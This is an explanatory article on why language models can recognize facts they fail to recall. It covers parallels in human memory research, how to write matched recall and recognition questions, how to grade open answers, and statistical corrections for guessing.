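# Gaps between recognizing and generating the same fact in language models

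## Recognition and recall of facts

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. There are two ways to test whether a model has learned a fact. In *recall*, the model answers an open question without being given any candidate answers. In *recognition*, it selects the correct answer from several options, or confirms or rejects a proposed answer. A model may succeed at only one of these for a given fact. It may confirm a fact that it fails to state in reply to an open question, or state a fact and then reject it in a true/false test.

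Take the capital of Australia. An examiner can ask an open question ("What is the capital of Australia?"), a true/false question ("Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or false?") or a multiple-choice question with Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as the options. The open question tests recall, and the other two test recognition. *Verification* is the form of recognition in which the model judges one proposed answer, as in the true/false question. The incorrect options in a multiple-choice question are *distractors*. Since a model can pass or fail each kind of test, there are four possible outcomes:

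| | Passes recognition | Fails recognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes recall** | Answers "Canberra" and also confirms or selects it | Answers "Canberra" but rejects it or selects another city |
| **Fails recall** | Answers "Sydney" but confirms or selects Canberra | Answers "Sydney" and also rejects Canberra or selects another city |

The *recognition-recall gap* is a model's recognition score minus its recall score on the same facts. Suppose that out of 100 facts, a model passes both tests on 50, only recognition on 20, only recall on 8, and neither on 22. Recognition is then 70%, recall is 58%, and the gap is 12 points, which is 20 minus 8. Facts the model only recognizes (bottom left of the table) raise the gap, and facts it only recalls (top right, the *reverse gap*) lower it. The gap can therefore be zero even when the two tests give different results for many facts.

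A model that answers "true" to everything will confirm that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so one correct verdict is weak evidence that it recognizes the fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore count two kinds of verification failure, which are rejecting a true statement such as "The capital of France is Paris" and accepting a false one such as "The capital of France is London". Generator-validator consistency is a separate measure of how often a model's verdicts agree with its own answers, whether or not they are correct.

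### How a language model answers

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question gets the same answer every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling), the model can miss a fact on one try and state it on the next.

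An open answer is therefore a chain of choices, and its probability is a product:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If each of an answer's four tokens has a probability of 0.9, the complete answer has a probability of only about 0.66. In practice, much of the risk of error may come at the start, because a model will probably complete "Can" as "Canberra" and "Syd" as "Sydney".

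Judging a statement true requires much less of a model than recalling the fact. After "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the model only has to give "True" more probability than "False". Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 as the answer to the open question and Canberra 0.35. Under greedy decoding it outputs Sydney, so recall fails. The same model may give "True" a probability of 0.8 after the statement about Canberra, because there Canberra does not have to be more probable than Sydney. The two results can disagree because they are probabilities of different continuations of different texts. The model might even judge "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true as well.

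Davidson and colleagues think it plausible that the gap is wider because recognizing an answer takes a decision over a few tokens, while generating one takes a sequence from the full vocabulary. They also cite statistical learning theory, in which learning to separate right answers from wrong ones is generally easier than learning the whole distribution of questions and answers. Both are reasons to expect a gap, but neither is a measurement of one. The argument about tokens is also somewhat weaker when a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, as the models in their experiments did, because the verdict then follows a long series of token choices too.

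The source of the fact also matters. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and the model can use a fact stored in them in any conversation. A fact supplied in the *prompt*, the text the model receives, is available only in that conversation. If the prompt includes an encyclopedia entry on Canberra, the open question mostly tests reading rather than what the model has stored. A recognition question draws on both sources, since the prompt supplies the name "Canberra" but the model must use its weights to judge whether the name is right.

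### What psychologists found in people

The terms recall and recognition come from research on human memory, as does the most useful distinction for interpreting a gap between them. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished what a person's memory holds (availability) from what the person can retrieve under given conditions (accessibility). They played recorded word lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analyzed results from 929 of them. In the lists, each category name came before its words, for instance "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". At the test, half of the students got a sheet of numbered lines and the other half got a sheet listing the category names.

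The students given category names recalled more words. Their advantage was largest on the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where they recalled 19.8 more words on average, or 126% more. Both groups had heard the lists under the same conditions, so the difference must have arisen at the test. Many of the words that the students without category names failed to write down were still in their memories.

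Guessing "bomb" from the category name "weapons" would explain only a small part of the cued students' advantage. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this against norms for the words that people freely associate with each category. On a 24-word list with four words per category, the cued students wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing would have made about 0.16 of those correct, but the actual advantage was 1.7 correct words. Once students had recalled anything from a category, they recalled about as many of its words without the category name as with it, so the cues helped by giving them access to the category.

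Both groups took a recall test. Tulving and Pearlstone considered comparisons of recognition with recall "only partly relevant" to their question, because a person taking a recognition test sees the whole item and only has to judge it, which may require less information than reproducing it. Similarly, a language model that confirms "Canberra" may have stored enough to accept the name but not enough to produce it. If the model produces "Canberra" itself after a hint or a rewording, that is better evidence of an *encoded fact*, meaning one that the model can reproduce under at least one favorable condition.

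People often have a sense of whether they would know an answer if they saw it. Hart (1965, *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*) tested this feeling in two experiments with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each answer they failed to recall, they predicted whether they would recognize it. They then took a multiple-choice test (the options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter). Their predictions were fairly accurate.

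Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, used a version of this procedure with 32 students. Given four options, the students chose correctly on 49% of the questions whose answers they had just failed to recall, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Their feelings of knowing predicted these successes only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. Nelson and colleagues think this is partly because a person can choose correctly by luck or by eliminating the distractors.

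Hart thought the feeling of knowing came from a process that monitors what is in memory. Koriat (1993) disagreed. In his model, the feeling comes from the attempt to recall and depends on how much relevant information comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. If Koriat is right, people can have a strong feeling of knowing even when the information that comes to mind is wrong, so the feeling is weak evidence that a fact is stored until a recall or recognition test confirms it.

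In the tip-of-the-tongue state, recall has not yet succeeded but seems about to. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, induced it by reading definitions of 49 uncommon words to 56 undergraduates. The students reported 360 such states. In the 233 where they turned out to know the word they were seeking, they guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. Someone looking for "sampan" might think of "Saipan", "Siam" or "sarong". So people can recall parts of a word when they can't recall the whole word. They find the word during about half of these states, according to Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*.

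Brown and McNeill counted a person as knowing a word they could not recall only if the person eventually recalled it or recognized it without further training. Similarly, a claim of *recall failure* in a language model requires that the model does not produce the fact and that there is separate evidence it has encoded the fact.

### Recall that includes recognition, and recall without it

In one influential explanation, recognition is usually easier than recall because recall includes recognition as its last step. John Anderson and Gordon Bower proposed a model of this type in 1972 and revised it in *A propositional theory of recognition memory* (1974). In these theories, as Muter (1984) describes them in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, memory is a network with a node for each concept, and studying a word attaches a tag to its node. In a recognition test, seeing the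 word leads straight to the node, and the person says yes if the tag is there. In a recall test, the person has to bring up candidate nodes, check each for the tag and report those that have it. Both recognition and recall can fail at the check, but recall can also fail at the search.

People sometimes recall words that they fail to recognize, which the simplest form of this theory implies is impossible. Tulving, in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they had completed two perfect trials. They then failed to identify about 10% of the second words in a recognition test. Tulving and Donald Thomson demonstrated the effect more fully in 1973. In such experiments, a person studies a pair such as glue–chair, later fails to recognize "chair" as a word from the list, and then produces "chair" when given "glue" as a cue. Tulving and Thomson explained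 this by *encoding specificity*, the principle that a cue works to the extent that it matches what the person stored during learning. Someone who stored "chair" together with "glue" may retrieve it more easily from "glue" than from "chair" alone.

The effect extends beyond recently studied lists. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, asked 54 people which surnames on a list belonged to famous people, then gave them cues for recalling the same names. Participants had failed to recognize 53.4% of the names they later recalled.

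Muter's 1984 experiment suggests that much of this recognition failure comes from names shared by many people. It tested 24 students on common surnames such as Cooper and unusual ones such as Kierkegaard. The students first tried to recognize the surnames on a list, then to recall them from cues like "Author of The Last of the Mohicans: James Fenimore". They recognized common and unusual surnames at almost the same rate (46% and 47%). But among the names they later recalled, they had failed to recognize about 35% of the common ones and only 1.4% of the unusual ones. A revised theory that allows several nodes per word can explain this difference. "Cooper" on a bare list may remind a student of a neighbor, whereas the cue leads to the novelist. Most people know of only one Kierkegaard, so the list and the cue lead to the same person.

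Muter's students had read every name on the recognition sheet shortly before the recall test, which may have helped their recall a little but probably doesn't explain so large a difference between common and unusual names. The better explanation is that the recall cue gave more information than the surname alone. Similarly, when a model generates a fact and then labels it false, it makes sense to check for differences between the two questions before drawing conclusions about the model's memory.

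These parallels are in behavior, and they do not establish that people and language models share a mechanism. One difference is that testing people can change what they remember, which is partly why Tulving and Pearlstone set aside their second recall test. Asking a model a question does not change its weights, so an examiner can ask the next question in a new conversation, unaffected by the previous one.

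*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) adapted a classic human recognition experiment by training 19 models on sentences they had never seen. A model "recognized" a sentence if the sentence was more predictable to it than a new one, and recalled it by completing the second half from the first. One exposure was generally enough for near-perfect recognition, while most models needed three for near-perfect recall of ordinary sentences. One would expect the same order in people, but the tests may not be comparable even where the scores are similar. Orhan inferred recognition from the models' probabilities and did not ask them whether they had seen a sentence, so a model could pass without being able to say that it had.

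### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Much of the machine-learning literature uses the term "generation-verification gap" for any case where a model judges outputs better than it produces them. Davidson and colleagues argue that the term covers at least three different things, then trace how training affects such gaps for facts.

A factual gap is a difference between a model's ability to recall a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and its ability to recognize it. Researchers can score both abilities against a known answer and, in principle, trace both to particular sentences in the training data.

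A *computational* gap exists because checking a solution can take less work than finding one. It is easy to multiply two large primes and confirm that they give a certain number, but finding the primes from the number is much harder, as far as anyone has shown publicly. Davidson and colleagues link this to the P versus NP problem in computer science and describe the difference as provable for many problems. That claim is too strong for the class NP as a whole, because P versus NP remains unsolved. Answers can be scored unambiguously here as well, but the ability to reason through a problem seems to draw on a large and scattered set of training examples.

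A reader has an *aesthetic* gap if they can recognize that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but cannot write anything like it. Language models can similarly prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it. These judgments have no objective score, and the training data behind them is presumably even more diffuse.

The distinction matters because evidence about one sort of gap may not apply to another. A model can check a multiplication it has never seen by working it out, but it cannot calculate that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Without outside sources, it has to rely on something it has stored, either the fact itself or other knowledge that makes the answer likely. Some factual questions can involve both recall and reasoning. To decide whether one composer was born before another, for example, a model can recall two dates and compare them, and it might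 fail at either step. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only single-hop facts, which link one thing directly to another, such as a capital to its country.

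## Writing matched questions about one fact

Suppose a model scores 85% on a multiple-choice medical exam and 45% on an open-ended trivia quiz. The difference does not establish a gap between recognition and recall, because the quiz may ask about facts the model never learned. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks (standard test sets) this way in *Knowing but Not Saying*, a study of fine-tuning. They acknowledged that benchmarks with different contents cannot show a difference on the same facts, and then asked the model the same questions in both formats.

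*Matched items* are questions that ask for the same fact in different formats and are otherwise as similar as possible. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built them by turning each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions. The model GLM4-9B got 63% of the true/false items right, 48% of the multiple-choice items, 27% of the open ones and 25% of the fill-in ones. Some of this spread comes from guessing, which is right half the time on true/false questions.

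### From one fact to several questions

Take the fact that Dorothy Hodgkin won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. An examiner could write these questions about it:

| Format | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Who won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | Dorothy Hodgkin |
| Open, reworded | Which scientist received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1964? | Dorothy Hodgkin |
| Open, reversed | In which year did Dorothy Hodgkin win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | 1964 |
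| True statement | Dorothy Hodgkin won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. True or false? | True |
| False statement | Robert Woodward won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. True or false? | False |
| Multiple choice | Who won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry? Kathleen Lonsdale, Dorothy Hodgkin, Robert Woodward or Max Perutz? | Dorothy Hodgkin |

The fact needs a single answer that will not change. Hodgkin was the only winner in 1964, but Max Perutz and John Kendrew shared the prize in 1962, so the same question about that year would have two correct answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question recall test, by cleaning up OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA test. They dropped ambiguous questions and questions on which sources disagreed, and corrected dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026),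 in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used web searches to check for second answers when they built their WikiProfile test, and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed.

An examiner can also invent facts and train a model on them. Davidson and colleagues did this with sentences such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". They knew which sentences had taught the model each fact, and the model couldn't work out the answer from other knowledge. But real facts are better for testing a claim about an existing model, because training on invented facts doesn't measure the gap that model already has, and a fact learned from ten sentences in a short training run may behave differently from one that appeared in thousands of documents.

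It helps to write the open question first, because it has to make sense without answer options. The multiple-choice version can then repeat the question word for word and add the options.

For verification, each fact should have at least one true and one false statement. The examiner can average the two results, as Davidson and colleagues do, or give credit only if the model accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. A model that always answers "true" scores 50% under the first rule and zero under the second. The second rule also gives one clear result per fact, which helps when comparing formats fact by fact. Liu and colleagues derived each true/false question from a single option and balanced the answers across the whole set, so a model that always answers "true" would still get credit for about half of the facts. The examiner can also ask in one conversation whether a statement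 is correct and in another whether it is incorrect. Davidson and colleagues use this double check because models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes.

False statements and distractors should be plausible. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". Calderon and colleagues matched their distractors to the answer by type and theme. The distractors in the Hodgkin question are Woodward, who won the chemistry prize in 1965, Perutz, who shared it in 1962, and Lonsdale, who was a crystallographer like Hodgkin. Lonsdale was also a woman, so Hodgkin's gender doesn't give the answer away.

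Adding options doesn't necessarily make a question harder. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took groups of five reading-comprehension questions with four options each and asked models to find all five answers in one list of 20. Accuracy fell by 3 points for the strongest model and 24 for the weakest. When the researchers kept the list at 20 but replaced the distractors with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice. The models could read the passage, so this didn't test stored facts, but it suggests that recognition scores depend heavily on how plausible the distractors are. A very close distractor may also be correct, so Eltahir and colleagues had three models look for such options and flagged a question if two of them named one.

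Asking each question in several wordings protects against a failure caused by one odd phrase. Liu and colleagues wrote three wordings for each format and counted the format as solved if the model got at least two right. Reversing the question changes its answer from a name to a year, so the reversed open question needs its own true/false and multiple-choice versions. Comparing it with the multiple-choice question about the winner's name would mix the effects of format and direction.

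### Settings that should stay the same

The examiner must also choose how the model produces its answers. Greedy decoding takes little compute, but it turns a near tie between two names into a complete success or a complete failure. Sampling several answers takes more compute but gives an estimate of how often the model gets the fact right. The examiner then needs a cutoff for counting the fact as recalled. Calderon and colleagues draw eight answers and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. In multiple choice, they also shuffle the options so the correct answer appears under each letter twice.

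Many current models can reason before answering an open question. They might list several chemists and check each one, which would make the recall test partly a test of recognition. Turning reasoning off gives a better measure of direct recall, but leaving it on is closer to how people use these models. Either setting is defensible if it is the same for both question formats, though running the whole test both ways is better. Web search should be off, because Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on their recall test when models can use tools.

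### Converting multiple-choice benchmarks

Writing thousands of matched items from scratch takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with a multiple-choice benchmark and remove the options. But a question may depend on its options. "Which of these scientists won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" can have one correct answer among four names, but without the names it has well over a hundred. Options also show how specific an answer should be. Hodgkin was born in Cairo, so if the options for "Where was Hodgkin born?" are all cities, the answer is "Cairo", but without options "Egypt" is also correct.

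Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, were early to convert multiple-choice questions to open form on a large scale, using questions from nine benchmarks. They first asked GPT-4 whether each question could be answered without its options. When they checked 100 of the rejected questions by hand, about 40% were suitable, so they had GPT-4 rate the rejected questions from 1 to 10 and restored those that scored at least 5. This left 23,839 of 41,955 questions, on which GPT-4 averaged 88.7% in multiple choice and 61.3% in open form.

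Part of that drop was an artifact. In HellaSwag, one of the nine benchmarks, the task is to give the most plausible continuation of a scene, and GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 24%. Many continuations are plausible, so a good answer often doesn't match the answer key. Myrzakhan and colleagues left HellaSwag out of their final ranking for this reason. Without it, GPT-4's average drop shrinks from 27 points to 22. Their filter tested whether a question could be answered without options, but not whether it had only one answer, so other benchmarks may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

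Later conversions filtered questions more strictly. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had two people check that each question was specific enough to answer without options and had a unique answer. More than half of the questions failed. On the remaining questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points and the best models reached about 60%. The filter also shifted the mix of subjects toward science and mathematics. A fair comparison therefore requires recalculating the multiple-choice score on the remaining questions instead of using the published score for the full benchmark.

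Liu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of four models judged that it had a unique answer, did not depend on its options and could be graded automatically. Two models then reviewed each rewritten question, and a third settled disagreements. Human annotators who checked a sample scored the rewrites 97.8% for preserving the meaning, but only 91.7% for preserving the answer and 90.7% for being understandable on their own. Even after this screening, faulty rewrites could account for a difference of several points between formats.

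The size of the drop varies widely with the questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 11 models averaged 66% on GPQA-Diamond questions with options and 51% without them, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored 9.2 points higher with multiple choice on MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, but their scores on a set of "AI factual recall" questions differed by a statistically insignificant 1 point between formats. Some of these gaps reflect more than factual recall, because many academic questions also require reasoning, and removing the options removes a way to check one's work.

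It also matters whether a model answers from its weights or from a web search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots questions about that day's news in both formats. Across 850 pairs, accuracy was 86.9% in multiple choice and about 71% in open form. The chatbots were searching the web, so this comparison shows how much the options helped them find and use news reports, but it provides little evidence about facts stored in their weights.

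### Grading open answers

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, but an open answer can be correct in many forms. A grader that rejects some of these forms lowers the recall score without affecting the recognition score, which creates a gap caused by the grading.

Exact match, which accepts only the wording in the key, is the most likely to cause this. It would reject "Dorothy Crowfoot Hodgkin". In the fine-tuning study by Chen and colleagues, 77% of a sample of 300 new exact-match failures were mismatches of format or length. Token F1, a measure of word overlap, is more forgiving but penalizes extra words. If the key is "Sweden", the reply "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 instead of 1 because only one of its four words matches. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives this example and reports that one model's score shifted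 by 34 points when only the instructions for how to answer changed.

A list of accepted aliases helps, but it will probably be incomplete, especially if a model writes it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied answer keys written by models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. In a deployed system with 43,227 scored items, missing answers outnumbered wrong additions by about 10 to 1. Having a model review the list may not solve the problem, because models in their experiments noticed planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

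The usual alternative is to have another model grade the answers. It should receive the question, the reference answer, the response and instructions on what to accept. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), for instance, tells its grader to accept aliases, abbreviations, translations and small spelling differences, but to reject related entities. Without the reference answer, grading depends on whether the grader can recognize the fact, so its own failures would affect the recall score of the model it is grading. When Chandak and colleagues compared model graders with a rule-based check on mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the check was 0.98 with reference answers and 0.72 without them, where 1 is perfect agreement.

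It is best to settle the grading rules before seeing any results. For the question about the 1964 prize, they might look like this:

| Response | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothy Crowfoot Hodgkin | Correct | It is another name for the same person |
| Hodgkin | Correct | The prize and year make clear which Hodgkin |
| Dorothy Hodgkin, for discovering penicillin | Correct, with a note | The name is right and the added claim is false |
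| A British crystallographer | Partial | It is true but does not identify the winner |
| I think it was Robert Woodward | Incorrect | It commits to a wrong name despite the hedge |
| The Swedish Academy | Incorrect | It does not name a scientist |
| Dorothy Hodgkin or Robert Woodward | Not attempted | It does not commit to either name |
| I don't know | Not attempted | It gives no answer |

Most of these rules follow Haas and colleagues, who also give an acceptable range for many numerical answers. The rule for irrelevant answers comes from *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test whose original grader too often labeled wrong answers "not attempted". The penicillin case is debatable. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) argues for separating correct answers with valid elaboration from those with false additions. That makes sense for judging how trustworthy a reply is, but the model should still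 get credit for the name when the test is whether it can recall the winner.

Counting partial answers as wrong widens the gap, while leaving them out removes facts that the model may half know. Calderon and colleagues leave out partial and ungradable answers, which together make up under 5% of responses. With so few, the choice hardly changes the gap. If there are many partial answers, the examiner should report the gap both ways.

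Refusals can have a much larger effect. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of all questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 34.4% correctly. But Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while GPT-4o attempted nearly all of them. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 54.1% right and GPT-4o got 35.5% right. A model that declines open questions but always picks an option in multiple choice will appear to have a large gap even on facts it could have recalled. The cleanest solution is to ask for a best guess in both formats, or to allow "I don't know" in both. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often users get the fact.

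Using more than one grader can show how much the results depend on these decisions. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, three model graders agreed on 805 of 850 answers, and open accuracy ranged only from 70.2% to 71.1% across graders. The grading rule mattered more in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which tested 18 models on 79 open questions. All 18 models failed 19 of the questions when every judge had to accept an answer for it to count as correct, but only 3 when one judge was enough.

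### Comparing the results fact by fact

Suppose an examiner tests 1,000 facts in both formats and gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

| | Recognized | Not recognized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | 550 | 20 | 570 |
| **Not recalled** | 350 | 80 | 430 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Recognition is 90%, recall is 57% and the gap is 33 points. A model could get these averages by recognizing every fact it recalls, with 570 facts in the top left cell and none in the top right. It could also get them while failing to recognize 100 of the 570 facts it recalls. Only the paired results show how many recalled facts the model fails to recognize. They also identify the 350 facts to investigate as possible recall failures, though some of these will be lucky guesses. The 20 facts in the reverse gap are also worth checking, because some may have a faulty question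 or a distractor that is also correct.

A model can have similar average scores in two formats but succeed on different items in each. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved about 52% of a set of mathematics problems in open form, and about 50% when it had to judge every option separately, accepting the right one and rejecting the rest. But agreement between the two results on individual problems was only 0.43, on the same measure as before. Liu and colleagues found that GLM4-9B solved 77% of items in at least one of the four formats but only 12% in all four.

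*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, provides a four-way table of real results. Models passed both formats in 21% of cases, only multiple choice in 19%, only the open question in 6%, and neither in 15%. The remaining 39% were partially correct open answers, which the study set aside. These outnumber the 25% of cases in which the formats disagreed, so a different cutoff for correct open answers could change the three-to-one ratio between the two kinds of disagreement. In one case, all five models answered the open question correctly, but four chose a more dramatic distractor in the multiple-choice version.

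McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether a gap could be due to chance. It uses only the facts on which the formats disagree. Let *b* be the number of facts that the model only recognizes and *c* the number that it only recalls. If neither format were easier, each of these facts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

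χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (350 − 20)² / 370 ≈ 294

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 294 effectively rules it out. The size of the gap, which the test does not measure, is (b − c)/n, where *n* is the total number of facts. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here that is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 36 points.

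When the formats disagree on fewer than about 25 facts, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems six medical cases in both formats. The verdict changed in 16 of the 42 comparisons. In 10 of these the system passed only the open version, and in 6 it passed only multiple choice. Sixteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly with probability 0.45, so there is no good evidence that either format was easier, even though 38% of the verdicts changed.

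McNemar's test also assumes that the facts are independent. In *ClinEdge*, 6 of the 10 open-only passes came from a single case about the cervical spine, so the 42 comparisons contain less evidence than their number suggests. The same problem arises when many facts come from one article. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which tests models on several questions per video, handles this by resampling whole videos instead of individual questions. An examiner can do the same with articles by repeatedly drawing a random set of them, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap for each set. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. If the model's answers are sampled, some facts will also switch between right and wrong when the same open question is repeated, so it helps to run one format twice and count them.

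## Comparing scores from tasks of unequal difficulty

In the invented test of 1,000 facts, the model scored 90% on four-option multiple choice and 57% on the open questions. The 33-point difference overstates how much more it recognizes than it recalls. A model that knew none of the facts would still score about 25% on multiple choice by guessing and close to zero on the open questions, a gap of about 25 points.

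### Correcting for lucky guesses

The usual correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or picks an option blindly. Suppose it knows a share *s* of the facts, and each question has *k* options. It gets all the known facts right and 1/*k* of the others, so its accuracy is

a = s + (1 − s)/k

Solving for *s* gives the *chance-corrected accuracy*:

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The corrected score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for choosing correctly every time. In the example it is (0.90 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 87%, which reduces the gap from 33 points to 30. Open questions usually need no correction, because a blind guess at a name or a date is almost never right.

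The same reasoning applies to the 430 facts that the model failed to recall. It chose correctly on 350 of these and wrongly on 80. If the 80 are three quarters of its blind guesses, it guessed on about 107 facts and got about 27 of them right. That leaves 323 facts, give or take a dozen, that it recognized but did not recall. The correction can't identify which of the 350 correct answers were guesses.

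With two options the formula becomes 2*a* − 1, and the effect is much larger. In the four-format test by Liu and colleagues, GLM4-9B got 63% of true/false items right and 27% of open ones. The corrected true/false score is 26%, so the apparent 36-point gap disappears.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random from all the options, and it can subtract too little or too much when this is false. A model with partial knowledge may rule out two of four options and guess between the other two. It then guesses right half the time, and the formula subtracts too little. A model with a firm false belief picks the same wrong option every time. The formula treats those errors as unlucky guesses and subtracts too much, to offset lucky guesses that never happened. A habit of choosing option A doesn't bias the correction as long as the correct answer's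 position is random.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) used chance-corrected accuracy to compare recognition with recall. They asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers, first as an open question and then with four author lists to choose from. They scored recall from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the generated author list and the true one. For papers with at most two citations, recall was 0.009 and chance-corrected recognition accuracy was 0.789.

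The know-or-guess assumption fails in their harder version of the test. In the original test, the distractors were random names from the same field. When each distractor instead differed from the true list by one name, usually that of a real collaborator of the first author, corrected recognition for these papers fell to 0.528. A model that knew 79% of the author lists would have chosen them in both tests. The corrected score depends on the distractors, so it isn't a count of known facts.

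A generated list could also earn partial credit, while a choice was either right or wrong. When Zhong and colleagues gave credit only for complete and error-free lists, the largest gap for any group of papers rose from 0.909 to 0.957. This stricter scoring puts both tasks on an all-or-nothing scale, but it makes recall even harder, because the model has to produce every name, whereas it could recognize a list from one or two.

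### One memory strength behind both scores

In signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, each candidate answer has a strength that varies randomly around an average, and the model picks the strongest candidate. The theory doesn't divide facts into known and unknown. Suppose the strengths of wrong answers follow a normal distribution, and the correct answer's strength has the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime").

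If the correct answer has strength *x*, it wins only if all of its rivals are weaker than *x*. With *m* candidates there are *m* − 1 rivals, and each is weaker with probability Φ(x), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If the rivals are independent, the probabilities multiply. Averaging over all values of *x*, weighted by the normal density φ, gives

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

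Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, solved this equation numerically for up to 1,000 candidates. Their values give the following accuracies:

| d′ | Two options | Four options | Four options, chance-corrected | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 55% | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 76% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 94% | 41% |
| 4 | >99% | 99% | 99% | 76% |

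An open question resembles the last column, since any name in the model's vocabulary could be the answer. At a separation of 2, the model picks the right answer from four options 82% of the time but produces it only 12% of the time. Correcting for chance removes 6 points of that difference. The memory is the same in both tests and nothing goes wrong in retrieving it, but on the open question the right answer must outscore 999 alternatives instead of 3. A large gap therefore doesn't by itself show a separate fault in retrieval.

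The formula is idealized. Real rivals aren't independent or equally strong. For example, Sydney is a much stronger rival to Canberra than Darwin is. The strengths of correct and incorrect answers may also differ in spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as its strength and tested three small models on trivia. In all 42 conditions, the strengths of correct answers were more spread out than those of incorrect ones. This wider spread tends to make recall better than the table suggests, because more of the correct answers are strong enough to beat many rivals.

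### Telling the two accounts apart

Zhong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o fails mainly at retrieval. They note that the gap was largest for papers with a moderate number of citations, which fits theories in which recall includes a search and recognition does not. But the same pattern is predicted if recall and recognition both depend on a single memory strength. In the table, the corrected gap is just under 40 points at a separation of 1, rises to 64 at 2, then falls to 53 and 23 at larger separations.

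The size of the gap doesn't settle the matter either. For papers with 33 to 64 citations, corrected recognition was 0.945 and recall was 0.038. A separation of about 3 would produce roughly these scores if the true list had a million rivals, which is not absurd given how many teams of researchers are possible. At the other extreme, the base version of Llama-3-8B in Cacioli's study chose correctly on 80.4% of four-option questions, which implies a separation of 1.91, and answered 59.2% of open questions correctly at a low-randomness setting. With that separation, the formula predicts the open-question score if there are only about 14 candidates, or fewer after allowing for the many correct answers the grader missed. If the number of rivals can be anything from a dozen to a million, the strength account will fit almost any pair of scores, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

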